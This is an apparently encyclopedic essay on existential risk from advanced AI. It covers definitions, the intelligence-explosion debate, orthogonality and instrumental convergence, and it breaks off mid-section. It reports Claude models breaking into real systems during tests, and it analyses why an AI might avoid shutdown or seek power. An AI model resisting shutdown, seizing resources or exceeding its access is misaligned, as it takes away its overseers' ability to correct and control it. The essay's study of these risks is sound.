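# Existential risk from advanced AI: the arguments, and what may be done in the name of survival

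## What existential risk from AI means, and the argument in outline

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that advanced AI will cause human extinction or permanently end human control over humanity's future. Some of the people who build the most capable AI systems think the danger is real and near. Other researchers and writers think it is far-fetched and distracts from the harm AI already does. They disagree partly about facts, including whether machines will come to outperform people, what the machines would then do, and whether anyone could stop them. The dispute is also moral, because someone who accepts that AI might end humanity still has to decide what a government, a company or a citizen may do to other people to prevent it.

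### Existential catastrophe

An existential risk is the risk of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another event that permanently destroys most of what humanity's future could have been. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord shaped this definition. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) included any outcome that would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail" its potential. Ord shortened this in *The precipice* (2020) to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He meant extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, or a dystopia with no way out.

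The simplest case is extinction, which an AI system could cause by designing and releasing pathogens until nobody was left. Permanent disempowerment leaves people alive but unable ever to regain control over their collective future. This could happen if AI systems ran the armies, power stations and factories, kept people fed, and defeated every attempt to take back control. The term "global catastrophe" has no agreed definition, according to the review *Extinction of the human species*, but it usually covers serious damage to human well-being across the world. Bostrom's example is a world war fought with conventional weapons, which would be horrible but would leave humanity able to recover eventually.

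People who argue about AI often don't distinguish extinction from disempowerment. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a survey that asked AI researchers about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A single answer to that question covers both extinction and a future in which billions of people are alive but permanently disempowered.

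A definition of existential catastrophe has to specify how much of the future must be lost, and how certainly, before an event counts. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) tests definitions against the case of a totalitarian regime that takes over the world. Advanced technology makes the regime almost certain to last until humanity dies out, but there is a 1% chance that someone overthrows it. The concept is plainly meant to cover this takeover, but a definition based on the destruction of humanity's potential would exclude it if "potential" means the best future still possible, because a splendid future remains possible.

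Greaves therefore turns to expected value, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. One version of her definition counts an event C as an existential catastrophe if

$$E[V] - E[V \mid C] > \alpha \,(E[V] - E[V \mid X])$$

where V is the value of how things turn out, X is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, and α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90%, though she thinks 50% would also be reasonable. Suppose the future has an expected value of 100 units and extinction would leave zero. Suppose too that the dictatorship is worth 2 units if it lasts, and that its overthrow would bring back the full 100. After the takeover the expected value is 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 100, or about 3. The loss is 97 units, so the takeover qualifies despite the chance of escape.

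Greaves tentatively prefers a refinement based on what C would cause rather than what we would learn from C happening. Without it, discovering that a dictatorship was permanent would count as a catastrophe in addition to the dictatorship.

Neither Ord nor Greaves ties the concept to *Homo sapiens*. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes a passage in which Ord extends "humanity" to any new kinds of moral agent that people give rise to. Greaves accepts that, from an impartial point of view, AI could replace people without catastrophe if it were intelligent and sentient. Many people would still call such a replacement a catastrophe, and a definition that explicitly names human extinction matches that ordinary usage.

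### Longtermism, superintelligence and alignment

Expected value explains why small probabilities of extinction get so much attention. A policy that cut the risk by one in a million would save, on average, 8,000 of the eight billion people now alive, and far more if future generations count.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. The strong version makes it the most important feature of our most important choices. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill distinguish two forms of the strong version. The axiological form, which concerns what is good, holds that in the most important decisions people face today, the best options are those with the best effects on the far future. The deontic form, which concerns duty, holds that people ought to choose those options. The first does not imply the second. For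 example, a surgeon who killed one patient and used the organs to save five might produce the better outcome and still act wrongly. Deriving the duty requires a further premise, such as the stakes principle, which holds that other moral considerations give way once enough is at stake. People can fear extinction without accepting longtermism, however, because extinction would kill everyone now living.

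Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. The term describes performance and implies nothing about consciousness. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2026), who used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies, are racing each other towards superintelligence. He said their plan is to automate AI research.

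Alignment is the problem of making what an AI system does, and what it appears to aim at, match what people want. A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend, and it can do so without hating anyone. In practice, misalignment can be hard to tell from a mistake by the operators. Peter Hall describes an example from 2026 in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*. Anthropic's Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests that staff had mistakenly left connected to the internet. In July the company called the incidents failures of operations more than of alignment. In September, after finding a fourth incident, it put more weight on the models' biased reasoning and recklessness.

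### The argument in four premises

The case for existential risk from misaligned AI comes in many versions, but most of them share this outline:

1. AI will become far more capable than people.
2. Some such AI will pursue goals that conflict with human survival or control.
3. People will not stop it.
4. The result will be extinction or permanent disempowerment.

Premise 2 is only about "some such AI", so a hundred well-behaved systems do not refute it, although they might help people stop one that misbehaves. Premise 3 is as much about politics as engineering. People might fail to notice the danger, or be unable to stop a system cleverer than they are. They might also see the danger and carry on, because each company or country expects a rival to continue if it stops.

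The final step has drawn some of the sharpest criticism. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, grants that superintelligence will presumably arrive one day, but he does not believe that machines are trying to take over the world or will be anytime soon. Even if they were, he argues, someone would still have to show how motive and intelligence together lead to the death of every human, and he has never seen anyone do so with any sophistication. This is a serious objection to the claim about extinction, because people are numerous, scattered and hard to kill off completely. It is much weaker against the claim about disempowerment, because an AI that wanted control would not have to kill everyone.

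The four premises are worded with "will", and few people could be confident of all of them. Doubts also compound, so someone who gave each premise an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, should give all four together about 41%. But a risk worth taking seriously is enough to raise the ethical question, so "might well" could replace "will" in the premises. Catastrophe could also happen without premise 2 being true, if a small group of people used perfectly obedient AI to set up a dictatorship that nobody could ever remove.

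### From Good to Coxon

The British mathematician I. J. Good published the core of the idea in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine would design better machines, which would design better ones still. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

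Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made that proviso the main problem. Bostrom argued that an extremely intelligent machine could have almost any goal, and that very different goals would give it the same reasons to gather resources and resist shutdown. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, which said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks on which current AI rests. The statement included no account of how AI might cause extinction and no estimate of how likely that was, so people could sign it for different reasons.

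Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, were far more definite in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argued that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and that governments should ban companies from building one.

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he accused both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, without calling it fake,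 and said that private companies should not be making such a decision alone. He told Madison Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors but feared that it would have to. His testimony is therefore much stronger evidence of what insiders believe and the incentives they face than of misconduct.

Two Anthropic employees confirmed Coxon's account of what insiders believe. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, wrote that Coxon was correct, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks said that more senior employees were generally more concerned, according to Constantin's *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (2026). A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". Senator Bernie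 Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. By early October, Coxon was due to testify before the New York City Council, which was considering a package of AI bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

Some critics focused on the people giving the warnings. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argued that the AI industry had imposed the story of extinction on everyone else and had come to believe its own myth. Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, answered the general charge of hype by arguing that experts outside the companies are just as worried, and that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks the warnings are insincere, but it does not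 address Ball's point, or Marcus's similar one, that sincere engineers may know little about how the world works outside their field.

In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), the psychologist Steven Pinker turned down Alexander's challenge to a public debate but repeated that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous", starting with the "paperclip maximiser", an imagined AI that consumes human bodies as raw material for paperclips. Alexander replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), and in November Pinker published another long essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). Artem Dinaburg, a security specialist at the company Trail of Bits, told Hall that the incidents so far had generally been security incidents, and that better security practice might be the more attainable place to start.

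### The ethical question

If the argument establishes a serious risk, can concern for survival justify restricting civil liberties or dissent, or leaving vulnerable people worse off?

Sanders's proposed ban raises a problem for civil liberties. Training the most advanced AI now takes enormous data centres, which inspectors can find. If it became cheap enough for a small group to do on ordinary hardware, a state might have to monitor what people do on their own computers to enforce the ban, including millions of people it had no reason to suspect.

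The case about dissent starts from Coxon's own position. A company's managers sincerely believe that humanity's best hope is for them to reach superintelligence before a more reckless rival. They may see a public warning from one of their researchers as a threat to human survival, because it could slow their company instead of the rival. If they are right about the rival, may they require their staff to stay silent, or ask a government to do it? Coxon described similar reasoning to Mills, saying that what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China could help justify pushing ahead.

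The clearest risk to vulnerable people is that they could lose funding. Before writing about extinction, Ord worked on global poverty and founded Giving What We Can, whose members had pledged over $1.5 billion to highly effective charities, according to Andy Fitch, who interviewed him. Marcus guesses that people who warn of AI doom have attracted close to a billion dollars in funding. A dollar spent on AI safety research cannot also pay for malaria treatment. If a tiny cut in the risk of extinction has more expected value than the lives of several thousand sick children, a donor who goes by expected value will fund the research. The donor may owe those particular children nothing, but a health ministry that moved its budget in the same way would be abandoning patients who have a claim to its care.

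## Whether AI will become far more capable than people

The first premise of the argument is that AI will surpass the human level. If it weren't going to, none of these ethical questions would be pressing. People defend a modest version of the premise and an explosive one, and often shift from one to the other. The modest version is that AI systems will eventually exceed the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, however long that takes. The explosive version is that they will do so within months or a few years, because AI will speed up the research that produces better AI.

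### Extrapolating from one model to the next

In his October 2026 reply to Pinker, Alexander made a very short argument for the modest version. He argued that OpenAI's GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the series will surpass people. He supported this by citing failed predictions that progress would stall. In 2022 Marcus had noticed that GPT-3 couldn't count the trophies on a table after someone put down two and then one more. Alexander predicted that larger models would overcome such failures and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't, but GPT-4 could do the sum. By October 2026 an internal OpenAI model slightly more advanced than GPT-6 had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

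The nonprofit METR estimates the length of task that an AI model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. That length has doubled every four to seven months, according to Tadepalli (2026) in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Hinton, Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, report a faster recent pace in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, with a doubling about every three months since 2024. If that pace continued, by mid-2028 AI would complete tasks that take an expert several months.

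But a 50% success rate is low for work that has to be right, and the tasks come mostly from software and research. Chan and colleagues add that systems with high benchmark scores may not speed up real work. GPT-6 still fails some debugging problems from OpenAI's research that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute see no reason for the trend to stop near the human level. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) point to the board game Go, where AI went from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest within about a year. The example shows that the best human performance is not a natural limit, but it is a poor guide to how fast a machine would overtake a biologist or a diplomat, because Go has fixed rules and a program can play itself millions of times.

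Alexander accepts that improvement will level off eventually, but says nobody has a compelling argument that it will do so at any particular point, including just below the human level. This is a good reason to expect the modest version to come true, but not by any particular date.

### The intelligence explosion

I. J. Good's chain of self-improving machines became known as the intelligence explosion. A simple model shows what it would take. Let R be cumulative research input, meaning all the work that has gone into improving AI so far. Capability is R raised to the power r, where r stands for the returns to research. Once AI does the research, research effort is proportional to capability. With suitable units,

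$$\text{capability} = R^{r}, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = R^{r}$$

The time R takes to double from any starting level is then

$$\int_{R}^{2R}\frac{dx}{x^{r}} = \frac{2^{1-r}-1}{1-r}\,R^{1-r}$$

for any r other than 1. Doubling the starting level multiplies this time by 2^(1−r), so each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the last. For r = 1.3 that is about 0.81 times, and for r = 0.8 it is about 1.15 times. Suppose the first doubling takes a year:

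| r | 1st doubling | 2nd | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 months | 13.8 | 20.9 | 41.8 |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.3 | 12 months | 9.7 | 5.2 | 1.8 |

If r is 0.8, AI still does all the research and keeps improving, but more and more slowly. When r is 1.3 instead, the time per doubling shrinks so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into about 64 months.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field believes capability would literally become infinite, and he shows that the infinity in the models comes partly from treating feedback as instantaneous. In practice, one AI has to finish improving the next before the next can start work. Ord calls the length of this loop the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date, and capability stays finite however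 much each round adds. Growth could still outpace any exponential curve. Training a leading model can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, so a real explosion might look like a series of ever larger jumps a few weeks or months apart.

### What the estimates of r rest on

The outcome in this model depends on whether r is above 1. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that r could be above 1. They considered a software explosion, in which AI improves its own algorithms while the stock of chips stays the same.

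Economists usually write r as λ/β. The number λ measures how much faster progress goes when more researchers work at once, and it is below 1 if they duplicate one another's work. The number β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. In the simple model above, λ is 1.

Some of the most-used figures come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which compared growth in published papers, as a stand-in for research effort, with estimates of how fast software had improved. Its central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9 across computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The 90% interval for language models was 1.07 to 3.21, but the intervals for the other two fields included values well below 1, with one extending down to 0.38.

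Chan and colleagues used these estimates to project how quickly AI would improve. They averaged the estimates for the three fields, which gave λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and assumed that software quality now doubles every 4.5 months. Each doubling would then take about 76% as long as the one before, and after roughly 17 months AI would be progressing ten times as fast as today. This projection assumes that AI has taken over all AI research and that nothing else slows progress.

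A reason for caution about the 17-month timetable is that it uses a λ of 1.40, which looks implausible. At that value, doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace of progress, whereas Ord and Tadepalli both cap λ at 1. Setting λ to 1 and keeping r the same lengthens the 17 months to about 23, though progress still accelerates.

The data have worse problems, as Ho and Whitfill explain. Counting papers on language misses ideas from other fields, such as the "residual connections" in today's language models, which drew heavily on work in computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method based on OpenAI's staff and computing power, but this method ignores research done outside the company. They put annual growth at 1.1 for software efficiency, 1.3 for computing power and 0.85 for staff, all as continuous rates, and gave computing power two-thirds of the weight.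 If staff get the remaining third, r is about 0.96.

A shortage of computing power could also block an explosion directly. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and a million automated researchers with no extra chips might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. In one standard model, Ho and Whitfill find that holding chips fixed cuts every estimate of r by two-thirds, from a range of 1.2 to 1.9 down to 0.4 to 0.6. Much therefore depends on how far chips and researchers can replace each other. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) fitted two models to data from four leading AI companies between 2014 and 2024 and got conflicting answers. Chan and colleagues conclude that a software explosion is probably impossible if useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, but nobody yet knows whether they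 do.

Tadepalli's estimate, from late October 2026, separates two kinds of progress that a single r runs together. Efficiency is how much research AI does per unit of computing power on tasks it can already perform, so higher efficiency amounts to more automated researchers. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can perform at all. Numbers can't make up for missing capability. Tadepalli finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Each kind of progress has its own return, and the lower one decides the outcome:

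$$r^{*} = \min(r_{\text{efficiency}},\; r_{\text{capability}})$$

An explosion requires r* to be above 1, and automating part of the research isn't enough by itself to cause one. On Tadepalli's assumptions, AI that could do half of all research tasks would raise research capacity at most about sixfold, even with unlimited computing power, because people would still have to do the other half.

Tadepalli puts the return on capability at 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and the return on efficiency at 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations. It occurs in none of the fifth where efficiency improves most slowly and in 85% of the fifth where it improves fastest. Existing estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ by a factor of about ten, so the 49% mostly reflects ignorance about that rate. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and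 training, and a shortage of it would make an explosion less likely.

### Thorstad's case against the explosion

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) rejects the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Curves like this have misled people before. A famous 1960 model implied that the world's population would become infinite by 2026 if growth continued on the same pattern.

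Thorstad also expects research to get harder. In the 1950s a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs, and by the 2000s it produced less than one. Using AI researchers wouldn't help, he argues, because any sensible researcher makes the easy discoveries first. Bottlenecks can also limit progress. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. Physical limits and costs matter too, since the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.

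Diminishing returns don't settle the question, because r already accounts for them. An r of 1.3 means that ideas are getting harder to find but the research workforce is growing fast enough to compensate. Thorstad's stronger point is that even a slight decline in research productivity adds up over many rounds of self-improvement. Evidence that r is above 1 today therefore doesn't show that it will stay there while AI improves a thousandfold. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 but don't know how much progress would come first.

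His remaining objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, yet few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in playing strength. This is a real difficulty for anyone who expects intelligence itself to explode, but it weakens the modest version much less, because linear gains were enough to carry chess and Go programs past every human player.

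Thorstad also examines philosophers' arguments for an intelligence explosion. David Chalmers had claimed that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence he cited Alan Turing, who was not very different from an average person but designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that one case from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made, can't show what would happen over many rounds of self-improvement. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers.

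Bostrom argued that AI would improve explosively if people or machines put great effort into improving it while improvement stayed easy. Some of his reasons for expecting it to stay easy were plausible, such as that a system could be trained on far more text. Thorstad replies that gains of this kind soon run out.

Thorstad was right about how weak the evidence was. Economists have since replaced the anecdote about Turing with estimates of r. That is an improvement, but an interval from 0.45 to 2.52 is still far weaker evidence than he asked for.

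### Is intelligence one thing?

Pinker's objection also challenges the modest version. He argued in an open letter of September 2026 that people who predict doom treat intelligence as a "quantity of power" that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to AI and finally to an omniscient superintelligence. He thinks that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly. Its knowledge of the world also depends on observation and experiment. Thought alone cannot reveal whether a new drug damages the liver after five years of use, because people have to take it for that long to find out.

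Alexander replied that his argument needs only the ordinary judgement that later models are more intelligent than earlier ones, and doesn't require intelligence to be a mysterious fluid. He also argued that a general factor is less mysterious than it sounds. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern that psychologists call g, and researchers have found similar patterns in rats and across animal species. The AI models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in those skills.

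The comparison between AI models is weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-6 had far more computing power than GPT-2 and almost any two abilities that improve over time will be correlated. But the first premise hardly depends on why the abilities improve together. If training larger models keeps improving many abilities at once, AI could overtake people at nearly all cognitive work even if its intelligence is made up of separate mechanisms.

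Pinker replied at length in November. He criticized *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander had helped write, and noted that the year the forecasters had once considered most likely was about six weeks away, though their median dates were somewhat later. He still calls intelligence a mechanism and not an elixir, according to Robbins (2026), who judged the exchange in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*. Robbins's Rand asks "Smarter at what?" in response to Alexander's claim that AI will be smarter than humans.

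"Nearly all cognitive work" is a fair answer to that question and doesn't require omniscience. Pinker's point about experiments is much stronger as an objection to claims about speed, since a superintelligence would have to wait for the results of a drug trial just as people do. AI research is less affected, because an AI can change a program, run it and see the result within the data centre. These experiments still use chips and time, so for AI research Pinker's objection depends on whether computing power is a bottleneck.

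### The evidence in late 2026

Alexander's example of Navier–Stokes is strong evidence that AI can do original work at or beyond the level of the best human specialists, and against the view that it will remain a clever imitator. But mathematicians don't have to wait for experiments, so Pinker's limit matters least in mathematics. The result supports the modest version of the premise, even if AI never helps to build its successors.

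The best evidence for the explosive version comes from inside the AI companies. At Anthropic, AI wrote a few per cent of approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026, according to Chan and colleagues. In March 2026 AI did 1% of the company's research and development work with only broad direction from people, and by August it did 26%. By these figures, AI is taking over more of the work, but they don't measure whether the work is producing better AI any faster.

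Google DeepMind looked for that effect, and its safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), published in October, found no significant speed-up in the company's own AI progress. AI was writing most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google put down to more computing power and investment.

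A few weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This need not be a contradiction, because the newspaper uses "recursive self-improvement" for any case where AI helps scientists to design, train or debug its successors. Such help could be important and still only keep progress steady as ideas get harder to find. Google could also be releasing models more often without improving them faster.

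The October finding is better evidence than the later remark, because it concerns a measured rate, while the remark is an executive's judgement. The finding is evidence against the claim that an explosion had already begun at Google DeepMind, but it doesn't rule out a later one, since a feedback loop may stay weak until AI can do the last few tasks that hold up research. Chan and colleagues also judge that the gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, though they think newer systems are probably getting close.

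### Whether the argument needs an explosion

The main argument doesn't depend on an explosion, because its first premise is not about speed. If AI overtook people gradually over twenty years, it would still end up far more capable than they were. Many AI researchers seem to have expected something slower than an explosion. In the survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the median estimate was a 20% chance that technological progress would become dramatically faster within two years of AI reaching the human level, and an 80% chance that it would within thirty years.

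AI does not need ever-faster growth to outnumber human researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI reached expert level and cost about as much to run as today's systems, one leading company could already run the equivalent of at least two million top researchers. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe a scenario they consider conservative, in which total research effort grows about fivefold each year for the decade after AI matches people, or roughly ten million times in all.

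An explosion matters more for the third premise, that people will not stop a dangerous AI. Ord warns that it would deprive society of the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems, and that it would widen the front-runner's lead over a rival only a few months behind. A single misaligned AI might also corrupt all of its successors. Laws would be harder to get right too, because a legislature that could pass a law, see it fail and amend it several times in twenty years might not finish a first draft in 17 months. Someone who doubts that an explosion will happen should therefore be more hopeful about stopping a dangerous AI, but not much less confident that AI will overtake people.

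## Whether capable AI would pursue goals that endanger people

The second premise of the argument is that some AI systems able to outthink everyone will pursue goals that conflict with human survival or control. The argument needs this premise because such systems would be harmless if their goals reliably matched people's. For decades the case for it was almost entirely philosophical, because nobody had a capable system to examine. By 2026 researchers had studied real models and found behaviour that looked like the pursuit of unintended goals, but nothing that amounted to a plan to take power from humanity.

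A goal here is any outcome that a system keeps steering towards when circumstances change, whether or not feelings are involved. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow asks why an intelligent machine should have desires, since most technology does its job without any. The question has some force for a program that answers one query and stops, but less for the agents that AI companies now sell, which can work on a task for hours and try another approach when something blocks them.

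### Orthogonality

According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. The weak form is only that such combinations are possible, so a superintelligence could, in principle, care about nothing except calculating the digits of pi. The strong form is that, unless its designers take great care, a superintelligence will probably have goals that are bad for people.

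The argument for existential risk needs something much closer to the strong form. A brilliant surgeon could want every patient dead, but that possibility doesn't make it likely that a given surgeon does. The weak form does rule out the reassuring idea that a sufficiently intelligent machine would automatically be good, but it gives no reason to expect that anyone will build a bad one.

Yudkowsky tried to supply that reason by picturing a space of all possible minds, in which human minds fill one tiny corner. A mind picked at random from that space would almost certainly be alien to us. But developers don't pick minds at random. As Gallow points out, an AI trained for a task seems more likely to want to do that task than to want any other particular thing. So whether the strong form is true depends on what training does to a system, and the size of the space of possible minds can't settle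 that.

### Could an AI question its own goals?

Even the weak form has critics. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the standard case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The prediction that a superintelligence would escape human control relies on general intelligence, the kind humans have but much more of it. The claim that intelligence can serve any goal relies on instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given end. But general intelligence includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth having. Humans sometimes change their goals after asking this, and Müller and Cannon see no reason to assume that a superintelligence couldn't do the same.

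Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. The existing program is superhuman at Go but endangers nobody, because it has no information about anything outside the board. To become dangerous, the improved version would need a view broad enough to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine capable of those thoughts would not also think that some things matter more than winning at Go.

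The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine could have this thought without changing its goal. An AI whose only final goal is to make paperclips might wonder whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, but its only standard for "better" is the number of paperclips. Changing its goal would nearly always mean fewer paperclips, so it would keep the goal it has. Häggström allows for exceptions, such as a more powerful AI that threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the first AI adopts the ecological goal, and offers 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The first AI would then switch because switching would result in the most paperclips.

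Häggström admits that his reply is slightly circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a fixed final goal like this. The assumption would fail if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them compelled the agent to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Even if they were true, people might not be safe. Bostrom once considered that morality might require maximising pleasure, in which case a superintelligence might convert human brains into some material that produces pleasure more efficiently.

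Müller and Cannon are right that nobody has shown orthogonality to hold for a mind that can examine its own goals. But this is little reassurance, because a mind that questions a goal may not replace it with a kinder one. Many intelligent people have thought hard about ethics and then done terrible things. Müller and Cannon also accept that a purely instrumental AI could cause very great damage if people designed or used it badly.

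### Instrumental convergence

An AI whose final goal has nothing to do with people might still endanger them through the means it chooses. Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher, imagined a computer whose goal was to play the best possible chess. More computing power and a secure supply of electricity would help it. It would also have a reason to avoid being switched off, even if nobody had given it an instinct for survival. Stuart Russell, another AI researcher, made the same point about a robot sent to fetch coffee, which can't do so "if it's dead".

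Bostrom generalised this into the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means. The means he listed are self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. An AI whose only goal was to calculate more digits of pi could use the land, energy and raw materials that people depend on, and might treat people as a threat to the calculation.

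A small decision tree shows where the idea gets its force. A robot stands at a fork. One path leads to shutdown, which is a single end state. The other leads to a junction where the robot can choose between three end states, A, B and C. Nobody knows what the robot values, so let its values for the four end states be independent random draws from the same continuous distribution. Ties then have zero probability, and each end state is equally likely to be the best of the four. Three of them lie beyond the junction, so the robot should avoid shutdown with probability 3/4. If there were n end states beyond the junction, the probability would be

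$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

or about 99% for n = 100.

In this model, the robot avoids shutdown only because it will probably like another outcome more, not because it fears death or values power. The result also depends on the robot being free to choose at the junction. If a die roll chose for it, the robot would compare shutdown with the average value of A, B and C. With values spread symmetrically around their mean, it would prefer shutdown half the time.

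### What Turner's theorems add

Real values are unlikely to be independent draws from one distribution. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more general result in *Optimal policies tend to seek power* (2021), which Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, explains and criticises. In their model, an agent moves between states and receives a reward in each one. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. They define the power of a state s as

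$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;E\big[V^{*}(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Here V* is the total discounted reward from the best plan starting at s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E is the average over all the rewards the agent might have. Power in this sense is the agent's average ability to get what it wants, across all the things it might want. Suppose each end state in the robot's tree lasts forever and has a reward that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Shutdown then has a power of 50, the average of a single draw, and the junction has a power of 75, the average of the highest of three draws.

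Turner and colleagues avoid the assumption of independent draws by shuffling the rewards. If the robot values shutdown at 10, A at 3, B at 2 and C at 1, it shuts itself down. But only 6 of the 24 ways to assign these numbers to the four end states give the 10 to shutdown. In the other 18, a patient robot goes to the junction. They prove, roughly, that if the futures open to an agent after one choice include a relabelled copy of the futures after a second, at least as many shuffles favour the first choice as the second. This is true at any discount rate and for any starting beliefs about the rewards, under some technical conditions. In such models, shutdown is usually a state that leads nowhere else, so most shuffles favour avoiding it.

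Turner and colleagues conjectured that agents that care enough about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources at everyone else's expense. Their proofs do not establish any harm to people, and most of the philosophical criticism concerns the conjecture.

### From useful power to dangerous power

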